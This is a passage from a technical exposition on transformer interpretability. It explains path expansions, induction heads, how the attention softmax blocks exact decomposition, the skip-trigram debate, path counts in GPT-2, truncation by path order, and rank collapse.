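The other three terms of the score are zero, because the embeddings are zero in the last four coordinates and the head's query doesn't depend on those coordinates. An OV matrix that copies tokens then raises the logit of "Sally".

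In the logit expansion, this appears as an ordinary path of order one, from "Sally" through the induction head to the output. The path does not include the previous-token head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports an experiment on a trained two-layer model. The researchers removed the first-layer heads' outputs from the final sum while holding the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors at their normal values. Accuracy fell from 99.99 to 99.98 percent. Someone who ranked heads by their own logit terms would have discarded the layer that the induction heads depend on.

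Elhage and colleagues tested the mechanism on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also found that the eigenvalues of both $W$ and the OV circuit were overwhelmingly positive in the induction heads. A positive real eigenvalue of $W$ means that some combination of tokens gets a positive score against itself, as expected if $W$ matches tokens with copies of themselves. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a model trained on a synthetic copying task developed previous-token heads in its first layer and induction heads in its second at the same time, around step 200, just as its loss dropped. This fits a mechanism in which neither kind of head helps much with the task without the other.

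*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) also proves that composition matters here, since a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one that can do the task. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers also suffice for heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens.

### Other terms that do the same job

The single term is the simplest way to build an induction head, but trained models often use more terms. Elhage and colleagues first reported that only one first-layer head in their two-layer model composed significantly with the second layer, but later found a bug in the code for that measurement. After they fixed it, the previous-token head mattered as much as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Other two-layer models seem to have a term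 of the form $A^{-1} \otimes A^{-2} \otimes W$, where the superscripts show how many positions back each pattern attends. This term compares the token before the destination with the token two before the source, so together with the basic term it raises the attention score when two tokens in a row match.

GPT-2 can get the same result through the query. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copies and brings back their position vectors. In "Aunt Sally! Aunt", the last "Aunt" would receive the vector for position 2. The induction head's QK matrix shifts that vector by one position and matches it against the vector for position 3. The term is $A^{\text{dup}} \otimes \text{Id} \otimes W$, where $A^{\text{dup}}$ moves information on the query side and $W$ pairs each position with the next. *Linking In-context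 Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares the two mechanisms and relates the query-side one to a model of how people recall lists.

Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs. Kamath and colleagues therefore split the stream by feature instead of by head. A feature is a direction that a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, learns to use in rewriting each stream vector as a sum of a few recognizable parts. The attention score becomes a sum over pairs of a query-side feature and a key-side feature, plus terms for a bias and for what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

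When the text contained "Aunt Mary Sue" earlier and "Aunt Mary" at the end, two kinds of feature pair contributed separately to the attention scores. The first combined "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", which is another form of the induction term. The second combined features for names of aunts and uncles on both the query and key sides, without matching the preceding word. In the "Aunt Sally" text, the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys at "Sally" in the heads most involved, and the model switched to generic aunt names. This is good evidence that this part of the score mattered, though the effect required changing between 3 and 10 percent of all heads.

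Score terms can also contribute to computations other than copying. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Pairing "yellow" in the query with "banana" in the key raised the scores of one set of heads and lowered those of another, while "red" had the opposite effects. The two sets carried different information forward from the same word. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

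One can split the weights instead of the residual stream. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, broke the matrices of a four-layer language model into simple pieces, each the product of one column and one row. An attention score is then a sum with one term for each pair of a query piece and a key piece, and one such pair detects "it" together with a linking verb such as "is". Most pieces spanned several heads, so listing paths by head may spread one computation over many terms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds features directly in the space of queries and keys, and it too can divide the scores only before the softmax.

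### Why the expansion stops at the softmax

The softmax exponentiates each score, which turns its sum of path terms into a product, so each term multiplies the source's unnormalized weight. It then divides by the row's total, so each source's final weight depends on every score in the row, including scores from paths unrelated to that source.

Suppose the head in the "Aunt Sally! Aunt" example has a second nonzero term that comes from the embeddings alone and gives "!" a score of 4 whenever the destination is "Aunt".

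| Terms present | Weight on "Sally" | Weight on "!" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| induction term | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| embedding term | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| both | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The score for "Sally" is 4 in both the second row and the last, and all of it comes from the induction term. But adding the embedding term lowers the attention weight on "Sally" from 0.93 to 0.49, and the amount the head adds to the logit of "Sally" falls by almost half. Adding the two terms' separate effects also gives the wrong weight. From the starting value of 0.20, the induction term alone raises the weight by 0.73 and the embedding term alone lowers it by 0.18, which would predict 0.75 rather than 0.49.

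If the embedding term had instead given 4 to all five positions, it would not have affected the attention pattern. A score term affects the pattern only through its differences across the row, so its size is a poor guide to its importance.

For small changes, the derivative of the softmax, which *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses to trace contributions back through queries and keys, gives the exact trade-off:

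$$\frac{\partial A_{ik}}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(\delta_{jk} - A_{ik}),$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Raising the score of one source lowers the weight of every other source in proportion to the weight it already has. With both terms present, an extra 0.1 on the score of "!" takes about 0.024 from "Sally".

The derivative can understate a term's importance when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. If the induction term alone gave "Sally" a score of 10, the attention weight on "Sally" would be 0.9998 and its derivative with respect to that score only about 0.0002, yet deleting the term would lower the weight to 0.20. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient-based methods could therefore miss the role of the token before the one an induction head attends to.

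One quantity still splits exactly after the softmax. The total for the row cancels when we divide one weight by another, so

$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik},$$

and the right side is a sum over path terms. We can say exactly how much each path contributes to a head's preference for "Sally" over "!", but to get the weight itself we need the whole row. We also can't substitute the score expansion into the logit formula and obtain one long sum of paths. Writing the exponential as a power series would produce products of two, three and any larger number of score terms, without end.

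In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace attention with a method that accounts for how sources compete in the softmax. They split each earlier component's output along the main directions of the head's QK matrix, and the resulting contributions add up exactly to the row of scores. They then remove the most influential contributions one at a time, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the weight on the chosen source drops below a threshold. An older version replaced the softmax with a linear stand-in, which caused it to include components that the attention did not depend on.

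On sentences where the model has to choose the correct name from two, the average traced graph shrank from 639 edges to 154 in the smallest GPT-2, and from 7,086 to 215 in Google's Gemma-2 2B. The new version also defines the candidate contributions more narrowly, so the softmax accounts for only part of that reduction. Kamath and colleagues' method has no comparable step. It lists the contributions at every position, but a person still has to look through them to see why a head did not attend elsewhere.

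### Are one-layer models sets of skip-trigrams?

Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer attention-only transformer as an ensemble of a bigram model, which predicts from the current token alone, and several skip-trigram models, and wrote that one can read the skip-trigrams off the weights. They noted in a footnote that each attention weight depends on all the source tokens. In 2023, Buck Shlegeris argued that the ensemble description is false if taken as a mathematical equivalence.

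Shlegeris's counterexample is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter after Q. In a set of skip-trigrams, the first letter adds some amount $f$ to the logit of T minus the logit of F, and the second letter adds some amount $g$. Getting all four strings right requires

$$f(A)+g(C) > 0,\quad f(B)+g(D) > 0,\quad f(A)+g(D) < 0,\quad f(B)+g(C) < 0.$$

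The first two sums add up to the same total as the last two, so that total would have to be both positive and negative.

A one-layer model with two heads can do it. One head gives B a much higher attention score than C and D, which get equal scores. The head adds nothing to the logits when it attends to B, raises T when it attends to C, and raises F when it attends to D. If the string starts with B, nearly all the attention goes to B, so the head adds almost nothing to the logits. If the string starts with A, the head attends to C or D and produces the right answer. The other head handles strings that start with B in the same way, with A and B swapped and T and F swapped.

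In the first of these heads, the entry for B changes no logit and only switches off the entries for C and D. Shlegeris suggested that a real head might predict related nouns in news articles but, in code, attend to programming keywords with no effect on the output. Its tables would then contain many strong noun skip-trigrams that never operate in code, and noticing this would require knowing which tokens occur together.

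Chris Olah, one of the framework's authors, replied that the skip-trigrams in the example compete for attention. Olah compared them to proteins that can bind to the same partner, where a strong binder can block a weak one, and said that the binding strengths are still the right numbers to know. Olah also acknowledged not having realized that competition could produce this kind of behaviour.

Shlegeris is right about the equivalence, as the inequalities prove. Olah is right that the tables are still enough to compute the model's output, provided one includes position and applies the softmax to the tokens actually present. "Ensemble" accurately describes how heads combine, because their outputs add. Within a head, however, the skip-trigrams share a total weight of 1, and a table entry determines how strongly a skip-trigram competes for that weight.

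It is less clear how much this matters in trained language models. Shlegeris mentioned an informal investigation in which bigrams and skip-trigrams described a model only moderately well. Adhikari presents the one-layer, two-head model that solves the names task as similar in spirit to Shlegeris's argument. It is weaker evidence, because skip-trigrams that take account of position could solve that task. They could add 1 to the logit of each name in the first two slots and subtract 2 from the logit of the name in the third, which would give the name that occurs once the highest logit. Skip-trigrams cannot predict all four of Shlegeris's strings correctly, even if they take account of position.

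Shlegeris also doubted the broader idea of reading a model as a sum of paths, because a softmax comes after the paths. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the framework, still recommends it in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, with the caveat, which he credits to Shlegeris, that the framework somewhat overstates how completely one can understand even tiny attention-only models.

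The objection could refer to either of two softmaxes, but it is stronger for the one inside an attention head than for the one that turns the final logits into probabilities. After the final softmax, each path still makes an exact contribution to the log-odds between any two next tokens. Later layers depend on the weights from a head's softmax, so finding what the logits would have been without one score path requires recomputing the whole row of weights and then every layer above it.

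## How the number of paths grows with depth

At each layer of an attention-only model, a path either goes through one of the $H$ heads or skips the layer, so it has $1+H$ options. A model with $L$ layers therefore has $(1+H)^L$ logit paths. To build a path of order $k$, we pick the $k$ layers in which it enters a head, and then one head in each. That gives $\binom{L}{k}H^k$ paths, as Dong and colleagues also count them, and the binomial theorem confirms that the orders add up to the total:

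$$\sum_{k=0}^{L}\binom{L}{k}H^k = (1+H)^L.$$

### GPT-2's paths by order

GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads. Leaving out its MLPs, the counts are as follows.

| Order | Ways to choose the layers | Ways to choose the heads | Paths | Share of all paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 144 | |
| 2 | 66 | 144 | 9,504 | |
| 3 | 220 | 1,728 | 380,160 | under 0.00001% |
| 10 | 66 | 12^10 | 4.1 × 10^12 | 17.5% |
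| 11 | 12 | 12^11 | 8.9 × 10^12 | 38.3% |
| 12 | 1 | 12^12 | 8.9 × 10^12 | 38.3% |
| All orders | | | 2.3 × 10^13 | 100% |

At one path per second, looking at all the paths of order one would take under three minutes, those of order two under three hours, and those of order three about four and a half days. All 13^12 paths would take about 740,000 years.

Each MLP adds one more optional stop, which doubles the options per layer from 13 to 26 and brings the total to 26^12, or about 9.5 × 10^16. This is the number of routes through the model's diagram, but not the number of terms in an exact sum, because the MLPs are nonlinear.

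Most paths are long. Drawing a path at random means picking one of 13 options at each layer, 12 of which are heads. The mean order is therefore $LH/(1+H) = 144/13$, or about 11 out of a possible 12, and 94 percent of paths have order 10 or higher. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers of 96 heads, the mean order is 95.

Elhage and colleagues note that the number of heads grows linearly with depth, the number of two-head combinations quadratically, and the number of three-head combinations cubically. They suggest that a model could use these combinations, or virtual heads, for small jobs that don't need all 64 dimensions of an ordinary head, such as tracking the tense of a text. But the 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 all use the weights of the same 144 heads, so training can't adjust one pair without changing many others.

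### Why the count doesn't show where the output comes from

The number of paths depends only on the number of layers and the number of heads per layer. Suppose we multiply every OV matrix in GPT-2 by 0.01 and keep the attention patterns frozen. Every term of order one shrinks by a factor of 100 and every term of order 12 by a factor of 10^24, but the counts in the table above don't change. If we set the OV matrices to zero, there are still 13^12 paths, even though the direct path supplies the whole output.

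An untrained transformer has exactly the same distribution of path lengths as a trained one of the same shape, so the distribution can't show which paths a trained model relies on. For this reason, one suggestion by Dong and colleagues looks weak. They found that, among several well-known transformers, GPT-3 had the distribution most concentrated on long paths, and they thought this might be connected to much smaller models having matched its performance.

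Whether most paths are long depends on how we divide the model. If each attention layer counts as a single unit, GPT-2 has 2^12 = 4,096 paths, with a mean length of 6 layers. If each head counts separately, the mean length is 11, because a path through $k$ layers splits into $12^k$ paths through heads, so longer paths split into more. The model's output is the same under both divisions.

The count by layers comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). The paper studies image classifiers in which each block of layers adds its output to a running vector, as in a transformer. A path either enters or skips each block, so a network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths. In the paper's network of 54 blocks, more than 95 percent of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks.

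Veit and colleagues then deleted blocks from the trained network. Deleting one block removes half the paths, but for most blocks this barely changed performance. Deleting ten blocks leaves one path in 1,024, but the network still classified about 80 percent of the images correctly, compared with about 94 percent when intact. Random guessing among the ten classes would be correct 10 percent of the time.

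Deleting blocks removes mostly long paths. If $d$ of a network's $n$ blocks are deleted, the share of paths of length $x$ that survive is $\binom{n-d}{x}/\binom{n}{x}$. After ten deletions, 34 percent of the five-block paths remain, but only 0.035 percent of the 27-block paths. Short paths also mattered most in training, where almost all of the gradient came from the 0.45 percent of paths that pass through 5 to 17 blocks.

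There is a catch in the $2^n$ count, since these blocks are nonlinear. Written out, the output of a three-block network is

$$y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3(\dots),$$

which has four terms rather than eight. The other routes sit inside the arguments of $f_2$ and $f_3$, and no algebra separates them unless the blocks are linear. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, note that the exponential count does hold for gradients. The chain rule turns each block into a linear map, and the product of these maps multiplies out into $2^n$ terms.

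The number of paths limits how large the output can get. In *On residual network depth*, Dherin and Munn (2025) argue that deep residual networks have needed normalization because a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ terms, and the output grows with the number of terms. They instead multiply each block's output by a small factor $\lambda$. If no block lengthens its input vector before scaling, the sum of the terms is at most $(1+\lambda)^n$ times as long as the input. With $\lambda = 1/n$, this limit stays below 2.72 at any depth, and networks with thousands of layers trained without normalization.

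With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$, however, accuracy was better and training stayed stable. The limit for 100 blocks is then about 13,800, so the terms were probably far from aligned. If they point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add instead, and the output's squared length is only about $(1+\lambda^2)^n$ times the input's, a factor that is again below 2.72. An exponential number of paths therefore need not produce an exponentially large output.

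### Neurons and token positions

In a network with no residual stream, paths can't skip layers, so they are all the same length and their number is the product of the layer widths. Liu and colleagues study a 12-layer MLP with 784 inputs and 128 neurons per layer, which has $784 \times 128^{12}$ paths to each output, or about 1.5 × 10^28. Those paths share only about 281,000 weights, and the method Liu and colleagues propose finds the strongest paths without listing the rest. In their three-layer network, each first-layer neuron reaches each output along 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths.

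Counting GPT-2's neurons separately also increases the number of paths. A path can then go through any one of 3,072 neurons in each MLP, instead of the MLP as a whole, or skip the MLP. This gives each layer 13 × 3,073 = 39,949 options and the model about 1.7 × 10^55 paths.

Token positions multiply the count again. Each head on a path moves information from some position to the same or a later one. For the last position of a text with $n$ tokens, a sequence of $k$ heads therefore allows

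$$\binom{n+k-1}{k}$$

different routes. In "The quick brown fox", that is 4 routes for a single head, 10 for a pair and 455 for twelve heads in a row. Over all sequences of heads the total comes to 8.8 × 10^15, about 376 times the count without positions. In a text that fills GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens, twelve heads in a row allow about 3 × 10^27 routes.

One rarely needs to list these separately, because the product of the attention patterns already adds them up.

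### Attention scores and other products

These counts exclude the paths that determine the attention patterns. The stream that enters layer $\ell$ is a sum of $(1+H)^{\ell-1}$ path terms. An attention score multiplies two such sums, one for the query and one for the key, so it has $(1+H)^{2(\ell-1)}$ terms. In GPT-2, a score in the second layer has the 169 terms counted earlier, and a score in the twelfth layer has $13^{22}$, or about $3.2 \times 10^{24}$, even with all earlier patterns frozen.

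Without frozen patterns the count grows much faster. Taylor's perturbation series had ten terms for two layers with one head each, because the second head could take either of two terms in each of its three inputs. In general, if the stream holds $N$ terms, each head in the next layer can combine them in $N^3$ ways, and the $N$ terms also pass through unchanged:

$$N_{\ell} = N_{\ell-1} + H\,N_{\ell-1}^3, \qquad N_0 = 1.$$

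With one head per layer, the number of combinations is 2 after one layer, 10 after two, 1,010 after three and more than a billion after four, compared with 16 paths in the four-layer logit expansion. With 12 heads per layer, three layers already give 2.2 × 10^14 combinations, more than the number of logit paths in the 12-layer model. Each combination is one way earlier terms can enter the calculation together, but because of the softmax, the combinations don't add up to the exact output.

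The same thing happens in any layer that multiplies its inputs. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if all $L$ layers are linear, there are $2^L$ paths, one for each subset of the layers. For nonlinear layers, the paper's method replaces each layer with polynomials similar to truncated Taylor series. The 2024 version suggests that also splitting every term by polynomial degree may make the number of paths grow faster than exponentially.

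To see how, take a block that squares its input and adds the result to the stream. From a starting value $x$, the first block gives $x + x^2$. The second gives

$$(x + x^2) + (x + x^2)^2 = x + x^2 + \big(x\cdot x + x\cdot x^2 + x^2\cdot x + x^2\cdot x^2\big),$$

which has six terms if we record which earlier terms each product came from. A stream of $N$ terms always becomes one of $N + N^2$ terms.

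| Blocks | Paths if all blocks are linear | Terms with squaring blocks | Highest power of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,806 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,263,442 | 32 |

The number of paths grows super-exponentially with depth when we record both the degree of each product and which earlier terms it combines. If we split by degree alone, growth would stay exponential. For example, if each block offered three degrees for every existing term, it would multiply the count by a constant.

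These products are also why Dherin and Munn give $\binom{n}{k}$ only as a lower bound on the number of terms of order $k$. A network of 12 blocks has $\binom{12}{3} = 220$ chains of three different blocks. If the blocks are nonlinear, there are also 286 third-order terms in which the second derivative of a later block is applied to the outputs of two earlier blocks, or to the output of one earlier block twice. These terms have the shape of a branching tree rather than a path.

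### Many paths over few edges

If we write out every path separately, we get a tree that repeats the same components, whereas the graph of components and edges shows each component only once. For a two-layer model with one head and one MLP in each layer, the graph has six nodes, including the embedding and the logits. Each node has an edge to every later one, for a total of 15 edges. A path can go through or skip each of the two heads and two MLPs, so there are 16 paths. The two numbers are nearly equal at this depth, but the number of paths grows much faster than the number of edges as layers are added.

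| Layers | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 16 |
| 3 | 28 | 64 |
| 6 | 91 | 4,096 |
| 12 | 325 | 16,777,216 |
| 24 | 1,225 | 2.8 × 10^14 |

Edges join pairs of components, so their number grows with the square of the depth.

The usual graph for GPT-2 has a node for each head and each MLP, and it gives every head separate edges for its queries, keys and values. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts the edges:

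| From | To | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| a head | a later head | 28,512 |
| a head | an MLP, or an MLP or the embedding to a head | 3,744 |
| an MLP or the embedding | a later MLP | 78 |
| any component | the output | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

The 157 edges into the output correspond to the 157 vectors that make up the final stream. Some versions of the graph also give each head separate nodes for its queries, keys and values, which adds 432 edges. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* leaves these edges out because cutting one is equivalent to ablating the whole head.

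A route through this graph can enter a head in three ways, so there are (1 + 36) × 2 = 74 options at each layer. Two layers of this size have 606 edges and 5,476 routes, and all twelve layers have 32,491 edges and about 2.7 × 10^22 routes. Doubling the depth to 24 layers would roughly quadruple the number of edges, to 134,245, and square the number of routes.

The graph stays small compared with the number of paths, even when every token position gets its own nodes. For prompts where the model must choose the correct one of two names, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports an average of about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it has 66^32 paths, or about 10^58, without counting positions separately.

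So few edges can carry so many paths because paths share edges, but some edges lie on far more paths than others. In GPT-2 without its MLPs, an edge from the output of a head in layer 6 to the value input of a head in layer 7 lies on 13^10 paths, about 138 billion, because a path has 13 options at each of the five layers before and the five after. An edge from the output of a head in layer 1 to the value input of a head in layer 12 lies on only one path.

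Researchers can therefore test every edge, but not every path. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests all 28,512 edges between GPT-2's heads and keeps 1,051, of which an expected 5 percent are false positives. The heads joined by these edges are typically five layers apart.

A list of edges does not show how they combine into paths. Suppose a head receives information from two earlier heads, A and B, and passes information to two later heads, C and D. These four edges form four paths. All four edges may matter even if A's information reaches only C and B's reaches only D. Distinguishing this case from one where all four paths are active requires measuring the paths themselves.

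## Cutting the expansion off by path order

GPT-2 without its MLPs has 2.3 × 10^13 logit paths, of which only 9,649 have order two or less. Dropping the rest gives a good approximation only if the sum of the dropped terms is small, which depends on how strongly each layer acts on the residual stream.

### Twelve layers with one number each

Suppose each of 12 layers multiplies the stream by a positive number $a$ and adds the result back. The stream $x$ becomes $x + ax$ at each layer, so the whole model multiplies its input by

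$$(1+a)^{12} = \sum_{k=0}^{12} \binom{12}{k} a^k.$$

The term with $a^k$ is the combined contribution of all paths of order $k$.

| Order | Term for a = 0.1 | Total so far | Term for a = 0.5 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 2.86 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 3.08 | 27.5 | 51.0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 3.13 | 30.9 | 81.9 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 3.14 | 24.8 | 106.7 |
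| 6 | 0.001 | 3.14 | 14.4 | 121.1 |
| 7 to 12 | under 0.001 | 3.14 | 8.6 | 129.7 |

With $a = 0.1$, orders 0 to 2 supply 91 percent of the output. With $a = 0.5$, they supply only 18 percent, and the largest term has order 4. The term of order $k+1$ is $a(12-k)/(k+1)$ times the term of order $k$. For $a = 0.5$ this ratio is above 1 when $k < 4$, so someone who computed only the first few orders would see each correction exceed the previous one.

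The share of the output that low orders supply depends on depth as much as on $a$. With $a = 0.1$ and 96 layers, the total is about 9,400, and orders 0 to 2 supply only 56 of it. If $a$ falls to 0.0125, so that $a$ times the number of layers is 1.2 as before, orders 0 to 2 again supply 88 percent. Dherin and Munn scale each block by one over the number of blocks, which fixes this product at 1. In the scalar model, orders 0 to 3 then supply at least 98 percent of the output at any depth.

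These terms are all positive, so every partial sum is less than the total. In a trained model, terms can have opposite signs, so a partial sum may exceed the total.

### A bound from the head matrices

The same series limits the error for real attention layers with frozen patterns. Let $H_\ell$ be the sum of the head maps in layer $\ell$, and let $\|x\|$ be the length of the longest vector at any position. An attention pattern takes weighted averages, and an average is never longer than the longest vector that goes into it. Only the OV matrix can lengthen anything, and the most it can do is multiply a length by its largest singular value, $\sigma$. So

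$$\|H_\ell\, x\| \le a_\ell \|x\|, \qquad a_\ell = \sum_h \sigma\big(W_{OV}^h\big).$$

Paths of order $k$ apply $k$ of these layer maps in a row. If no $a_\ell$ is larger than $a$, the remainder of the final stream after order $K$ satisfies

$$\|R_K\| \le \|x_0\| \sum_{k=K+1}^{L} \binom{L}{k} a^k,$$

which is the tail of the scalar series. For 12 layers with $a = 0.1$, stopping after order 2 leaves out at most 0.28 times the length of the longest starting vector.

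A logit is the dot product of the final stream with one row $w$ of the unembedding matrix, so its error is at most $|w|\,\|R_K\|$. If no logit at a position is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the loss there is off by at most $2\varepsilon$ nats.

The bound doesn't depend on the attention patterns, so it holds for every text. It is also very loose. If each of GPT-2's 12 heads per layer had a largest singular value of only 0.1, $a$ would be 1.2, and the bound would allow an output $2.2^{12}$, or about 12,900, times as long as the input. To reach that length, every head would have to receive an input in exactly the direction it amplifies most, and all heads in a layer would have to produce outputs that point the same way.

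In the small two-layer model from earlier, the bound is tight for the virtual head. The model's two heads have largest singular values of 0.5 and 2, so the virtual term can have a length of at most 1, which is the length of its actual value, $(0, 1)$. Head 2 doubles every direction, so it picks up everything head 1 added. A head in GPT-2 can pick up only 64 of 768 dimensions, so it may miss most of an earlier head's output.

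Elhage and colleagues measure how well two heads fit together with a ratio that takes this into account:

$$\frac{\|M_2 M_1\|_F}{\|M_2\|_F\,\|M_1\|_F},$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the OV matrices of the earlier and the later head, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is 0 if the second head picks up nothing from the first, and it can't exceed 1. Two randomly oriented matrices in 768 dimensions would score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, and Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape. But low scores for individual pairs don't settle whether one can drop all the virtual heads, since many small terms may add up to a large one.

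### Measuring a whole order at once

Computing every virtual-head term separately would be slow, and the work would grow exponentially with depth. Elhage and colleagues get the combined effect of each order by running the model several times on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream instead. Record the loss.
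3. Run it with the saved patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in run 2 instead. Record the loss.
4. Continue in the same way, always adding the outputs from the previous run.

In run 2 the residual stream never changes, so the loss reflects only the direct path. Every head receives the bare embeddings, and the saved outputs are the single-head terms. Run 3 adds these terms to the stream, so its loss reflects paths of orders 0 and 1.

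In general, the stream in run $n$ contains exactly the path terms of order up to $n-2$. This is true for run 2. Suppose it is true for run $n$. A head in that run receives all terms of order up to $n-2$ from the layers below it, and because its pattern is frozen, it maps each term separately. Its saved output therefore consists of the terms for all paths of order 1 to $n-1$ that end in that head. Run $n+1$ adds the saved outputs of all heads to the embedding. Every path of order at least one ends in exactly one head, so each term of order up to $n-1$ appears exactly once.

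A model with $L$ layers needs $L+2$ runs. The last run includes every order and must reproduce the normal loss, so it is a useful check on the code. An attention-only model with GPT-2's shape would take 14 runs, each using about as much compute as an ordinary forward pass. Stopping at order $K$ takes $K+2$ runs. Memory use is also modest, since only the attention patterns and one vector per head and position need to be stored.

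In the small model, let the second vocabulary token be the correct one.

| Run | Orders included | Stream at position 2 | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | (1, 2.5) | 0.201 |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | (1, 3.5) | 0.079 |

When Elhage and colleagues applied the procedure to their two-layer language model, the virtual heads as a group had a fairly small marginal effect on the loss. Single-head terms accounted for most of the model's improvement over the direct path. They then split these terms by layer and concluded that the second layer's heads were most worth studying. The programming error they later found in their composition scores affected only one diagram, so it doesn't undermine this result. Because the model has only two layers, the result doesn't show what happens at order three or above.

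### How far to trust the recorded losses

The procedure measures only V-composition. Every run uses the attention patterns from run 1, which already reflect earlier heads' effects on the queries and keys. An induction head's logit term therefore counts as order one, even though it depends on a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of the procedure could isolate Q- or K-composition. These would have to recompute the attention patterns from a truncated stream, and the softmax would then mix the orders.

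The differences between the losses also depend on which terms are added first. With no terms, both logits in the small model are zero and the loss is 0.693 nats. Adding the direct path lowers it by 0.380, then the two single-head terms together lower it by 0.112, and then the virtual head lowers it by 0.123. The direct path and the virtual head contribute the same vector, $(0, 1)$, so adding the virtual head first would have lowered the loss by 0.380.

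This happens because the loss is a convex function of the logits. When two terms shift the logits in the same direction, the one added second lowers the loss by less. The procedure always adds the longest paths last, which tends to make them look less important. Adding them last is the right comparison for deciding whether one can drop the virtual heads and keep everything else, but it is a poor basis for saying that the direct path is three times as important as the virtual head. The logits don't have this problem, because subtracting the logits of one run from those of the next gives the exact combined term for one order.

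A third limit is the choice of zero in run 2. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector on every text. The procedure counts this vector in the head's first-order term and excludes it from the direct path, even though it carries no information about the text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. If run 2 added such constants, the direct path would have a lower loss and the single heads would look less important. This would change the division among the orders but not the loss of the final run, because a constant inserted in run 2 passes through one more head in each later run until no layers are left.

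### Why long paths might carry little

Dong and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect short paths to matter most. They studied a stack of attention layers with no residual connections or MLPs, which has no short paths because every path passes through a head in every layer. They proved that, under certain conditions, the vectors at all positions quickly become identical as the stack gets deeper. This is called rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank one.

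Let $R$ be the part of the stream that differs between positions, which is what remains after subtracting the best-fitting common vector from every position. For one layer with a single head, the theorem's central inequality is

$$\|R'\| \le c\,\|R\|^3, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $R'$ is the differing part after the layer, $d$ is the size of the queries and keys, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the head's QK matrix times that of its value matrix. The norm here combines row sums and column sums. Applying the inequality $L$ times gives

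$$\|R_L\| \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\, \|R_0\|^{3^L}.$$

With $c = 1$ and a starting value of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Ordinary repeated averaging shrinks differences much more slowly, by a roughly constant factor each time.

The cube arises because differences between positions enter attention in three places. If all positions held the same vector, every destination would have the same attention pattern. The patterns of two destinations can differ only because of a term in the scores that multiplies $R$ on the query side by $R$ on the key side, which gives two factors. Attending to different positions changes the output only to the extent that the vectors there differ, which gives the third factor.

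The guarantee requires the starting differences to be small. With $c = 1$ and a starting value of 2, the bound rises to 8 and then to 512, so it doesn't show that the differences shrink. More heads don't remove the effect. With $H$ heads per layer, $c$ is $H$ times as large and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but each path's differences shrink much faster than the number of paths grows. MLPs can slow the collapse, since the bound multiplies $c$ by the largest factor by which an MLP can stretch the difference between two inputs.

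In experiments, Dong and colleagues saw collapse well beyond the range that the theorem covers. They ran three language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies, each 128 tokens long. When they removed the residual connections, the differences between positions vanished within a few layers in both trained and untrained models. Keeping the MLPs didn't seem to help. However, the MLPs had never received inputs like these before, and Dong and colleagues expected slower collapse after retraining.

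A residual stream can prevent the collapse because the direct path carries the original differences to the end. The proof covers only specially chosen weights. For instance, if all value matrices are zero, the layers add nothing and the differences survive. Dong and colleagues left open how much of the differences survives for weights in general.

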